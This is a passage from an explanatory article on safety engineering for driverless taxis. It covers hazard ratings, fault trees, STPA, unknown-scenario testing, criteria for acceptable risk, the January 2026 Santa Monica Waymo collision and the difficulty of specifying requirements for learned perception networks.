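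The ratings leave out how often the malfunction occurs. The analyst assumes that it does occur, and the ASIL then sets how rigorously the developers must work to make it rare. Werling and colleagues prefer to calculate the required rarity. For a short-lived scenario they write the rate of injuries as

λ = λₛ × p_b × p_c × pᵢ,

where λₛ is how often the scenario arises per hour, p_b the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, p_c the probability that a collision follows, and pᵢ the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. In one of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 50 hours of driving. A car that never reacted would always hit it, and one such collision in ten would be fatal, so the rate would be 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal collisions per hour. If the budget for this scenario is one per billion hours, the car may fail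 to react only once in two million encounters. The standard's table gives the same hazard S3, E2 and C3, which is only ASIL B.

Not every hazard leads to a requirement. Werling and colleagues also consider a tree that falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens about once in 170 million hours and accept the risk without a countermeasure. For automatic lane changes, they suppose that the calculation requires a lower failure rate than the planned sensors can achieve, and they recommend leaving the function out of the product. They chose these figures for illustration, so they are not evidence about BMW's car.

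### Controllability without a driver

Controllability covers what the driver or other road users do to avoid the harm. Guidance in ISO 26262 reserves C2 for cases in which at least 90% of them would succeed. In a driverless taxi, only the other road users count. If half of the pedestrians jump clear, as in the invented figures used earlier, the rating stays at C3. If the taxi brakes hard for no reason, most drivers behind it can brake too, so an analyst might reasonably choose C2. Controllability therefore still applies, but the people who control the hazard have no training for it and may not notice it in time.

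Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. One problem is that developers may be tempted to count the taxi's own backup systems. Suppose a developer claims ASIL C on the grounds that an independent emergency brake makes the hazard normally controllable. The brake would then need to meet only ASIL C, although the argument for that lower grade depends on the brake working. Werling and colleagues reserve controllability for what people can do. They put other circumstances that would prevent a collision into the definition of the scenario, which may lower its exposure rating.

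Without a driver, safety also depends on more of the software. Werling and colleagues compare two failures of a lane-keeping assistant. A violent jerk of the steering is uncontrollable even for a driver with both hands on the wheel, so it requires an ASIL D safeguard, but a limit on steering force provides one without any cameras. A gentle drift out of the lane stays within that limit, but the driver corrects it, so the developers can tolerate perhaps one such drift per 1,000 hours and confirm the rate on the road. In a driverless car nobody corrects the drift, so preventing it depends on the cameras, the networks that interpret their images and the planner.

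### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident. Engineers put an event such as "the taxi does not brake for the pedestrian" at the top of the tree and write its possible causes below it. They join the causes with OR if any one is enough and with AND if all must occur together. Suppose perception misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and the main and backup brakes each fail once in 10,000 uses. If the brakes fail independently, both fail once in 100 million uses. The top event then has a probability of about 0.00001 + 0.00000001. Almost all of this comes from perception, so a third brake would not be worth its cost.

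Failure mode and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, starting from the components. Engineers list how each one can fail and trace the effects upwards. If the lidar's motor seizes, for example, the computer stops receiving distance measurements, detects the gap within a fraction of a second, and pulls the car over. The method is good at finding single failures that nothing else would catch, but poor at finding combinations of failures.

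Both methods work best for parts that either function or don't. ISO 26262 suggests fault trees for random hardware failures, where databases supply the failure rates. According to Werling and colleagues, perception errors are harder to model because they come in degrees and depend on the weather and on how other road users move. The rate of one missed pedestrian in 100,000 could vary from one in a million at noon to one in a thousand on a wet night.

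### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. She treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when a human or machine controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. The taxi example can illustrate the method's four steps.

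The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a pedestrian's death or injury. The hazard is that the taxi is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a place where a person is, or may be about to step. The resulting constraint is that the taxi must drive slowly enough to stop in time.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and components give commands, which receive them, and what information comes back. Staff in the operations centre set the limits of operation, install software and answer the car's requests. The planning software commands the brakes and the motor. Sensors and perception software send the planner information about the car's surroundings, and the car sends logs and requests to the staff. Every controller has a process model, which is its current information about the thing it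 controls. For the planner, this is a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds.

Next, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For the planner's command to brake, the result might look like this.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The planner does not brake although a pedestrian is in the taxi's path |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The planner brakes hard for a shadow while a lorry follows closely |
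| Too early, too late or out of order | At 40 km/h, the planner brakes when the pedestrian is less than 16 metres away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still crossing |

Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. The one in the last row of the table can occur even if no part fails. A woman steps off the far kerb, the taxi detects her, and it slows to 20 km/h. She then walks in front of a van standing in the next lane, which hides her from the taxi. The tracking software deletes any object that the sensors have not detected for one second, because otherwise false detections would pile up and the taxi would keep braking unnecessarily. The planner's list now shows an empty lane, so the taxi accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds and reaches 31 km/h. The woman comes out from behind the van 8 metres ahead.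 The taxi needs 10.4 metres to stop and hits her at about 19 km/h. If it had stayed at 20 km/h, it would have stopped in 5.4 metres.

The sensors, the tracker, the planner and the brakes all met their specifications. A fault tree could include this sequence only if somebody had already thought of it, and a list of component failures would not lead anyone to it. STPA leads analysts to it because they have to ask why the planner would release the brakes too early, which happened here because its process model was wrong. They can then write a new constraint, such as requiring the planner to treat the space behind the van as occupied until the sensors have seen that it is empty. The same error occurred in practice in May 2026, when Waymo's software lost its record of a police officer's signal as crossing vehicles hid him.

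STPA also covers the people in the control structure. A remote assistant may tell the taxi to proceed based on a picture that is three seconds old, and the analysts can check that command against the same four rows. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show which of two hundred unsafe commands matters most. The four ways a command can be unsafe apply to every command, but the analysts still rely on their experience to identify the circumstances that make it unsafe.

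### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 sets out a separate procedure for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers rate severity and controllability but assign no ASIL. If both ratings are above zero, they must estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a criterion chosen beforehand. They also look for functional insufficiencies (gaps in the specification or limits of performance) and the triggering conditions that turn these into dangerous behaviour. They examine the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse separately.

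In the hidden-pedestrian case, the one-second rule is an insufficiency of specification and the van is the triggering condition. A pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit street exposes a limit of performance if the cameras and lidar together detect her only from 12 metres away, too late for the taxi to stop from 40 km/h. Engineers can start from a known weakness, such as poor contrast at night, and ask which streets and clothes would expose it. They can also start from a list of street conditions and measure how much each one shortens the detection distance.

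The triggering conditions for failures in learned components can be hard to guess. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows one image in which a detector missed a person next to a light pole, and another with a missed cyclist and a false detection on a lane marking. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls that his team also found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor road works, where people wear such clothes.

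Familiar things can also combine into an unfamiliar situation. Koopman gives the example of a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A data set may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of this difference.

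Under ISO 21448, engineers who find an insufficiency can improve the system, restrict its use, hand authority to someone else or take measures against misuse. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so the options are mostly improvements and restrictions. For the dark coat, the operator might add a thermal camera or limit the taxi to 25 km/h on unlit streets, so that it can stop in about 7.5 metres.

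### Hazards in components with no ASIL

A manufacturer that runs the two analyses separately can miss hazards that fall between them. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm give a hypothetical example from driver assistance. A car lets its driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. On a similar road beside a motorway, the perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, and the driver is offered hands-free driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

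Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the function gets QM and no ASIL. Under ISO 21448 the same event also gets S2 and C2, and because both are above zero, the developers have to assess the remaining risk. Exposure lowers the ISO 26262 grade but does not affect whether ISO 21448 requires an assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues trace the hazard to a flaw in what the network learned, and they conclude that a QM label does not justify excluding an AI component from the ISO 21448 analysis.

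The example rests on an assumption that the remaining risk exceeds the criterion, so it shows that such a hazard is possible but not how common it is. The point about exposure does apply to robotaxis. ISO 26262 rates exposure for one vehicle, regardless of how many are on the road, so a situation with a low rating may still occur every day in a large fleet.

Werling and colleagues describe a different gap, which arises because engineers applying ISO 26262 take the car's specification as given and look for departures from it. If the specification does not mention potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, so the analysis produces no requirement to slow down. ISO 21448 covers gaps of this kind, but Werling and colleagues found that keeping two sets of documents consistent took extra work and risked leaving no one responsible for some matters.

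They therefore ran a single analysis of the whole vehicle and ignored causes at first. If a car brakes unnecessarily, the driver behind faces the same danger whether the cause is a programming mistake, a flipped bit in memory or a misclassified object. Ignoring causes also reduces the number of situations to examine. Rain makes a late reaction more likely but, on their account, does not change the harm a collision does to people, so it can wait for a later stage. BMW used this framework to develop a car that went through regulatory approval, although that car drives itself only in traffic jams and can still prompt a driver to take over.

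### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts all the scenarios a car might meet into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists them as follows. The examples are for the taxi.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian on a lit crossing, for whom the taxi stops in every test |
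| 2 | Known, hazardous | A dark coat on an unlit street |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The pedestrian hidden by the van, before anyone had thought of her |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, whom nobody has tested but for whom the taxi would stop |

Developers work to shrink areas 2 and 3. They use analysis and test driving to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, then improvements or restrictions to move them to area 1. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard is based on the assumption that developers can do enough of this before release to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Whether they can depends on how many kinds of unknown hazard exist, and developers can't determine that number from a test fleet's overall record.

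Imagine two worlds in which a test fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. In one world there are 10 kinds of surprise, all equally common, and in the other there are a million kinds. With K kinds, each turns up on average once in K million miles, so the share of kinds that the fleet meets at least once in M million miles is about

1 − e^(−M/K).

After 30 million miles, both fleets have had about 30 surprises. In the world with 10 kinds of surprise, the fleet has met 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, of them. In the world with a million kinds, it has met 30, or 0.003%. If the engineers fix every kind the fleets have met, the rate of surprises falls to one in 20 million miles in the first world and hardly changes in the second.

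Koopman made this comparison in 2018 with other numbers. The table adds his two cases and assumes that every repair works.

| Kinds of surprise | Test miles | Share of kinds met | Miles per surprise after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 million | 95% | 20 million |
| 100 | 1 billion | over 99.99% | 22 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 1,000,000 | 30 million | 0.003% | 1.00003 million |

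Engineers can tell whether surprises come in a few kinds or very many by counting repeats. With 10 kinds, each turns up about three times in 30 million miles, while with a million kinds, almost none turns up twice. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises so far whose kind has occurred only once. A company that keeps meeting new kinds of surprise has therefore not found enough of them, however many miles it has driven. The rule depends on what counts as the same kind. Driving between cones at dusk and driving between cones in rain might be one kind or two, depending on whether one repair fixes both.

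### The heavy tail

Koopman argues that on real roads a few kinds of surprise are fairly common, while a heavy tail of many other kinds are each very rare but together cause too much risk to ignore. Suppose half of the surprises come from 10 kinds and the other half from a million. After 30 million miles of testing and the matching repairs, the rate of surprises falls from one per million miles to one per 1.6 million. This early progress makes the method look successful, but after 200 million miles the rate is still one per 2 million, and further testing barely improves it.

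*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short summary by Koopman, concludes that a heavy-tailed distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The car would also have to cope with novelty and detect surprises. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the problem to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways traffic scenes can vary. It compares the problem to diagnosing a rare disease from complicated patient data. Neither paper measures how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's 2018 slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

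One reply is that a car can handle situations it has never met, just as a driver who has never seen a sofa on the road still steers round it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) accepts that nobody can anticipate every rare case, but notes that some are easy even if they never came up during development. This makes dangerous surprises less frequent, but does not by itself change the calculation, which counts only the surprises that the car handles badly. A stronger reply is that one repair can fix many related kinds of surprise. If each repair fixed a thousand of the million kinds, there would in effect be 1,000 groups, and 30 million miles would reveal about 3% of them instead of 0.003%, a large improvement that would still leave most of the groups unknown.

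A fix may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end networks make learned bad behavior hard to remove, but calls this speculation.

Simulation can also expose a driving system to rare events. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes and is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, the Waymo model can produce camera and lidar data for events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, an encounter with an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac. Engineers can also use it to replay a real drive with a different manoeuvre, or to convert ordinary dashcam video into the data that the car's sensors would have recorded.

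In 2018 Koopman objected that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. A generator that encodes broad information about the world weakens this objection because it can add details that no engineer specified, but an engineer still has to choose what to request and recognise a bad response. Waymo's announcement gives examples but no measurement of how closely the artificial lidar data match real data. One example, published in February 2026, is a generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. In April a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, so the ability to generate a flood evidently did not ensure that cars on the road responded correctly to one. Koopman expects generated training data to help but not to be enough.

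Companies also rely on staged release. Waymo (2020) described entering a new area with human drivers first, then with automated driving under a trained operator, and only later with no one at the wheel. By September 2020 its cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, including 74,000 driverless miles. A small fleet limits the harm while the company is still finding hazards. At one surprise per million miles, 100 taxis that each drive 150 miles a day meet one about every 67 days, while 4,000 taxis meet one every 40 hours. If the tail is heavy, each expansion brings more frequent surprises, with members of the public present.

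Developers who use staged release therefore accept that some hazards will still be unknown when driverless service begins. For Koopman, the question is whether they can catch enough edge cases for people to live with the risk from the rest. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis will depend on remote assistants in the meantime. This requires the car to detect when it needs help, and he warns that learned components tend to be overconfident in situations that are new to them.

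## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A company that opens a driverless service while some hazards are still unknown exposes the public to risk, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is small enough. The automotive standards call for a criterion but let the developer choose its value. Engineers and regulators mainly use five criteria, and the same taxi can meet one criterion but not another.

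### Five criteria

Congress passed an act in 1966 to protect the American public against "unreasonable risk" of vehicle accidents, and ISO 26262 similarly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. NHTSA judges whether a risk is unreasonable by looking at one pattern of behaviour at a time. As Koopman and Widen point out, the agency has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall record against that of human drivers. A self-driving taxi that was safer than human drivers in every other respect could therefore be recalled for repeatedly failing to stop for people in dark coats.

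British regulators mostly ask whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The judges held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a thermal camera would save one life for every 5,000 taxis that carry it, and the government values preventing a death at $10 million. The benefit is $2,000 per taxi. The operator must fit the camera if it costs $1,000, and probably also if it costs $4,000, because twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. At $50,000 the operator could leave it out. If cameras later become cheaper, the operator must redo the calculation.

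French railway engineers use a third criterion, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The taxi may therefore do worse in fog if it does better in other conditions. Whether it meets the criterion also depends on what it replaces. Koopman and Widen note that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than mass transit, so a taxi as safe as a private car could make a city less safe if its customers used to take the bus.

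The criterion of positive risk balance comes from a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the commission's rule that a licence is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Human driving includes drunk and exhausted driving, so a self-driving car could meet this criterion and still drive worse than a good driver.

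The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter comparison, with "careful and competent human drivers", and the United Nations rules of 2026 use nearly the same phrase. The Act also aims for better road safety overall, which is a form of positive risk balance. Nobody collects crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group, so regulators have to describe how such a driver would behave. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, gives this driver 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. At 40 km/h, a driver with those delays travels 12.8 metres before braking, compared with 5.6 metres for the example taxi. The taxi reacts much sooner, but the regulation's model covers only reactions, and a careful driver who had noticed children on the pavement might already have slowed down.

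### A target per mile and per hour

Positive risk balance is the easiest of the five to quantify, because human driving has a measured death rate. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. The rate for the first half of a year can be lower than the full-year rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates 1.05 for the first half of 2025 and 1.10 for the full year, so the calculation below starts from 1.10.

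The example taxi uses only city streets, so the national figure needs adjusting. The ratios in the table are rounded working assumptions, and a developer would replace them with local counts.

| Step | Assumption | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All US roads, 2025 | NHTSA's estimate | 1.10 |
| Remove rural roads | 30% of miles are rural, at 1.5 times the urban rate | 1.10 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96 |
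| Remove urban freeways | A third of urban miles are on freeways, at half the rate of other urban roads | 0.96 ÷ 0.833 = 1.15 |
| Remove drunk drivers | They account for 30% of the deaths and very few of the miles | 1.15 × 0.7 = 0.80 |
| Target | Half the harm of sober human driving | 0.40 |

The first two adjustments nearly cancel, but only by coincidence. The type of road can matter a great deal. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest. A company that compared its city taxis with the wrong roads could make an average system look excellent. Removing drunk drivers from the comparison is a policy choice, since robotaxis might save some of their victims.

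The target of 0.40 is one death in 250 million miles. If the taxi averages 15 mph (24 km/h) including stops, that becomes

0.40 × 10⁻⁸ × 15 = 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour,

or one in about 17 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 taxis that each drive 150 miles a day covers 219 million miles a year, so even a fleet that met the target would be involved in a death about every 14 months. There is also a trap in the counting. If a taxi and another car collide and one person dies, the company may count the whole death against its taxis' miles, while the national rate spreads it over the miles of both cars. The human baseline has to use the same rule.

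Halving the harm is also only one possible demand. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. From the baseline of 0.80, a hundredfold improvement would mean one death in 12.5 billion miles, a distance the same fleet would take 57 years to drive.

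### The hardware target for ASIL D

For functions rated ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour from random hardware faults. This target isn't directly comparable with the taxi's budget of 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, because it covers failures such as a loss of braking whether or not anyone is in the way. If one such failure in 50 killed somebody, the target would allow 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, about 0.3% of the taxi's budget.

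The hardware target also applies separately to each dangerous outcome that the designers must prevent, so a car with 20 such outcomes could have 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous hardware failures per hour in total and still comply.

More importantly for a driverless car, the figure covers only parts that break at random, such as a chip or a connector. It excludes programming mistakes and pedestrians whom a working system fails to recognise. In the earlier invented example, the taxi met 20 crossing pedestrians a night and failed to slow for one in 100,000. Over a ten-hour night, that is 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, 2,000 times the ASIL D figure, even if every chip works.

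### The case for judging by total harm

The argument for positive risk balance is that a death is equally bad whoever or whatever was driving, so the right policy is the one that leads to the fewest deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known version of this argument in 2017. They compared releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. They concluded that waiting would lead to more deaths in most of the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

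A much simpler model shows where the saved lives come from. It starts from 36,640 road deaths a year, NHTSA's estimate for 2025. Under early release, automated cars' share of all driving grows by one percentage point a year, and the cars are 10% safer than humans for ten years and 90% safer after that. Under the waiting policy, the cars go on sale only in year ten, when they are already 90% safer, and their share then grows at the same pace.

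In the first decade, early release means automated cars drive an average of 5% of the miles. This saves 0.05 × 0.10 × 36,640, or about 183 lives a year, and about 1,800 over the decade. In the second decade, the automated share of miles stays ten percentage points higher than it would have been without early release. This saves a further 0.10 × 0.90 × 36,640, or about 3,300 lives a year, and about 33,000 over the decade. Nearly all of the benefit comes from this head start rather than from the cars being 10% safer at the beginning.

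The conclusion therefore depends on whether early release produces a head start. Koopman and Widen doubt that it does, because they expect the industry to lose the public's trust by emphasising total deaths. If a few early deaths led to a ban that set adoption back by more than ten years, the same model would favour waiting. Cruise lost its permits in California about three weeks after a single collision, so this is a real possibility. Koopman and Widen also object that nobody can measure a small improvement in the death rate early in a deployment, because the fleet has driven too few miles. A regulator who licensed cars for being 10% safer would be relying on a prediction.

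Kalra and Groves's rule is also open to a moral objection. Someone hit by an early car would have borne a risk that a later, better car might have spared them, mostly for the benefit of future road users. Some people go further than the rule and argue that faster development justifies even a temporary rise in deaths, whereas the rule requires the cars to be safer than the average driver already.

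### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition, but argue that a car can satisfy it in ways that people would reject. They call one of these a risk subsidy. The average human in the statistics drives an old car, while a robotaxi is new and has automatic emergency braking. The braking might account for the whole improvement even if the driving software made the car less safe. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

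A car can also reduce total harm by shifting some of it onto other people. The following figures, in deaths per billion miles, are invented.

| | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Taxi A | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Taxi B | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Taxi A causes the least total harm. Koopman and Widen would object that it kills more pedestrians than human drivers do, and that those pedestrians never chose to ride in it. A 2020 European Commission report likewise says that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

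Koopman and Widen's next constraint is that the car must not drive negligently. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the particular case, and they write that saving a thousand lives does not excuse a person for one homicide. They want the same rule to apply to a computer driver, with its manufacturer held responsible. They also reject unlawful habits, such as rolling through stop signs, even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions. They argue that a company that finds a traffic law too strict should ask the legislature to change it.

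Obeying the law and avoiding blame would not be enough either. A self-driving taxi that often brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car, with the other driver at fault every time. Koopman and Widen would therefore compare both its total crashes and the crashes it is to blame for with the human baseline.

In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen build this approach into a set of new definitions, including the four below.

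| Term | Proposed definition | For the example taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including harm to people, animals, property or the environment, damage to the system itself, and negative effects on society | A blocked fire engine counts, even if no one is hurt |
| Risk | The probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with how important the consequences are to stakeholders | Ten minor collisions outside one school may matter more than ten spread across a city |
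| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on something else about the system | No more pedestrian deaths per mile than human drivers cause |
| Acceptable | "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case" | A good overall record cannot make up for one broken constraint |

The list of constraints can include both positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk, so the approach keeps these older criteria and adds to them.

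The definitions are vague in places. "Stakeholder" could mean a regulator, a fire chief, a passenger or a rival company. Since the car must meet every constraint, one stakeholder who demanded no collisions at all could rule out every car. A note to the definition of risk allows the consequences to be an overriding concern "regardless of probability". Read literally, this would also rule out every car, because any car can kill. Constraints can also conflict. A fire crew wants a faulty taxi out of the lane at once, but the passenger may not want to be left on the shoulder of a freeway. Koopman and Widen, who present their definitions as the start of a discussion, include no rule for settling such conflicts. Still, the current standard is no clearer, since it relies on "societal moral concepts", and an assessor can at least check a written limit on pedestrian deaths.

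Setting separate limits for many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a taxi is as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and an assessor tests each group with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real shifts of risk.

The constraints can also lead to more deaths. Choosing taxi B over taxi A means one more death per billion miles. If taxi A is the only one available, keeping it off the road means four more deaths per billion miles. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that limits on shifting risk may reduce the technology's benefits, but they expect the public to insist on those limits. Someone who judges by total harm could reply that the maker of taxi A should improve its pedestrian detection while the taxi is already saving passengers'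 lives.

### A child struck near a school

The two views lead to different judgements of the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 am. It turned left and drove at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

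Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports a speed below 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact. The company's model predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), with more than five times the energy. Waymo presented the difference as a safety benefit. This comparison is stricter than positive risk balance because the hypothetical human is always attentive and never tired, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains.

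A car braking at the example taxi's rate of 6 m/s² needs 4.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.5 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. Waymo's comparison therefore implies that the human would have started braking 2.7 metres, or about 0.35 seconds, later than the Waymo car.

Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this leaves out what a careful driver does before the child appears. Such a driver expects children at a school drop-off and slows down. He made the related point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

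We can test his argument with the same figures. If the car took half a second to begin braking, the girl came into view about 8 metres before the point of impact. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car would have stopped in 7.1 metres. A human driving at 13 mph (21 km/h) would also have stopped in time, even reacting 0.35 seconds later than the car. The delay and the braking rate are assumptions, and a slower car would have reached the spot at a different moment, so this does not reconstruct the crash. But it shows that driving a few miles per hour slower could have helped as much as the car's faster reaction. Driving 200 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 mph takes eight seconds longer.

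The collision may count in Waymo's favour if judged by total harm. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*) that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. Under Koopman and Widen's constraints, the car could have been negligent even below the posted limit if a careful driver would have gone more slowly. One collision cannot show whether robotaxis shift risk onto children, because that depends on how often human drivers hit children in similar streets.

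In June 2026 Waymo introduced a new model meant to represent "how a careful and competent human driver responds to traffic conflicts" (*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*, 2026). That description uses the regulators' phrase, but it still refers to the response to a conflict and doesn't specify how fast the driver should have been going beforehand.

NHTSA is investigating that earlier stage. In an inquiry opened on 28 January, it is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school and kept to the speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The opening document mentions a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles, and says the girl ran out from behind one of them. The NTSB's account of 3 March, which draws on video from the school and the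 car, instead describes a queue at a stop sign. An attentive driver would have had less reason to expect a child to get out of a waiting car than out of a double-parked one, but the school and the time of day were reason enough to slow down.

The NTSB confirmed the speed of 17 mph but gave no speed at impact, so the figure of under 6 mph still comes only from Waymo. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, asked Waymo through Axios to release its video. As of March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the NHTSA investigation but reported no outcome.

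## Writing requirements for a learned component

Engineers have to break down a target such as one death in 250 million miles into requirements for individual parts of the car, because a software team can't build from the target alone. Each requirement must be precise enough for a tester to check. Engineers know how to do this for brakes, but the method doesn't work for the network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like.

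### From a safety goal to a software test

Development under ISO 26262 follows a V-shaped process. On the left side, engineers refine a safety goal into system requirements and then into requirements for individual pieces of software. On the right side, testers check the finished pieces, then the system, then the car, each against the requirements at the same level. The example taxi has half a second between getting a usable view of a pedestrian and the brakes engaging. Its engineers might divide that time like this.

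| Level | Braking | Recognising pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The taxi stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path | The same |
| System requirement | The brakes take hold within 0.2 seconds of the planner's command | The planner's command follows within 0.3 seconds of a usable view |
| Software requirement | The brake controller passes on each command within 20 milliseconds | The network detects pedestrians |
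| Test | Send 100,000 commands and time each one | Unclear |

A programmer can write code for the 20-millisecond rule, and a reviewer can trace the code to the rule and the rule to the goal. If one command arrives late in the test, the code has a defect and someone corrects it.

"The network detects pedestrians" is not a complete specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out that the V model only works if engineers can specify a component completely, and they doubt that anyone can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. People seem to recognise such categories partly from rules and partly from examples. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, and use them to discard false detections, but the rest of the specification is in the training data.

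If labellers draw boxes around pedestrians but not around people riding kick scooters, the network learns to ignore the riders, although no document contains that rule. Tests whose images the same people labelled will not reveal the omission. Reviewing the specification therefore requires reviewing the images and labels. The training set is also finite, so it leaves out most of what can appear on a street.

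Werling and colleagues discuss an example of a numerical requirement, in which the car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate her to within one metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so enough testing will always find a violation. ISO 26262 calls for developers to resolve each error they find, which works for a fault such as a late brake command but not for a network that will always have some error rate.

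Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses "detect a pedestrian in the road" as his example of a superficial requirement. Its authors would still have to state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. He writes the result as a contract,

for all inputs i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

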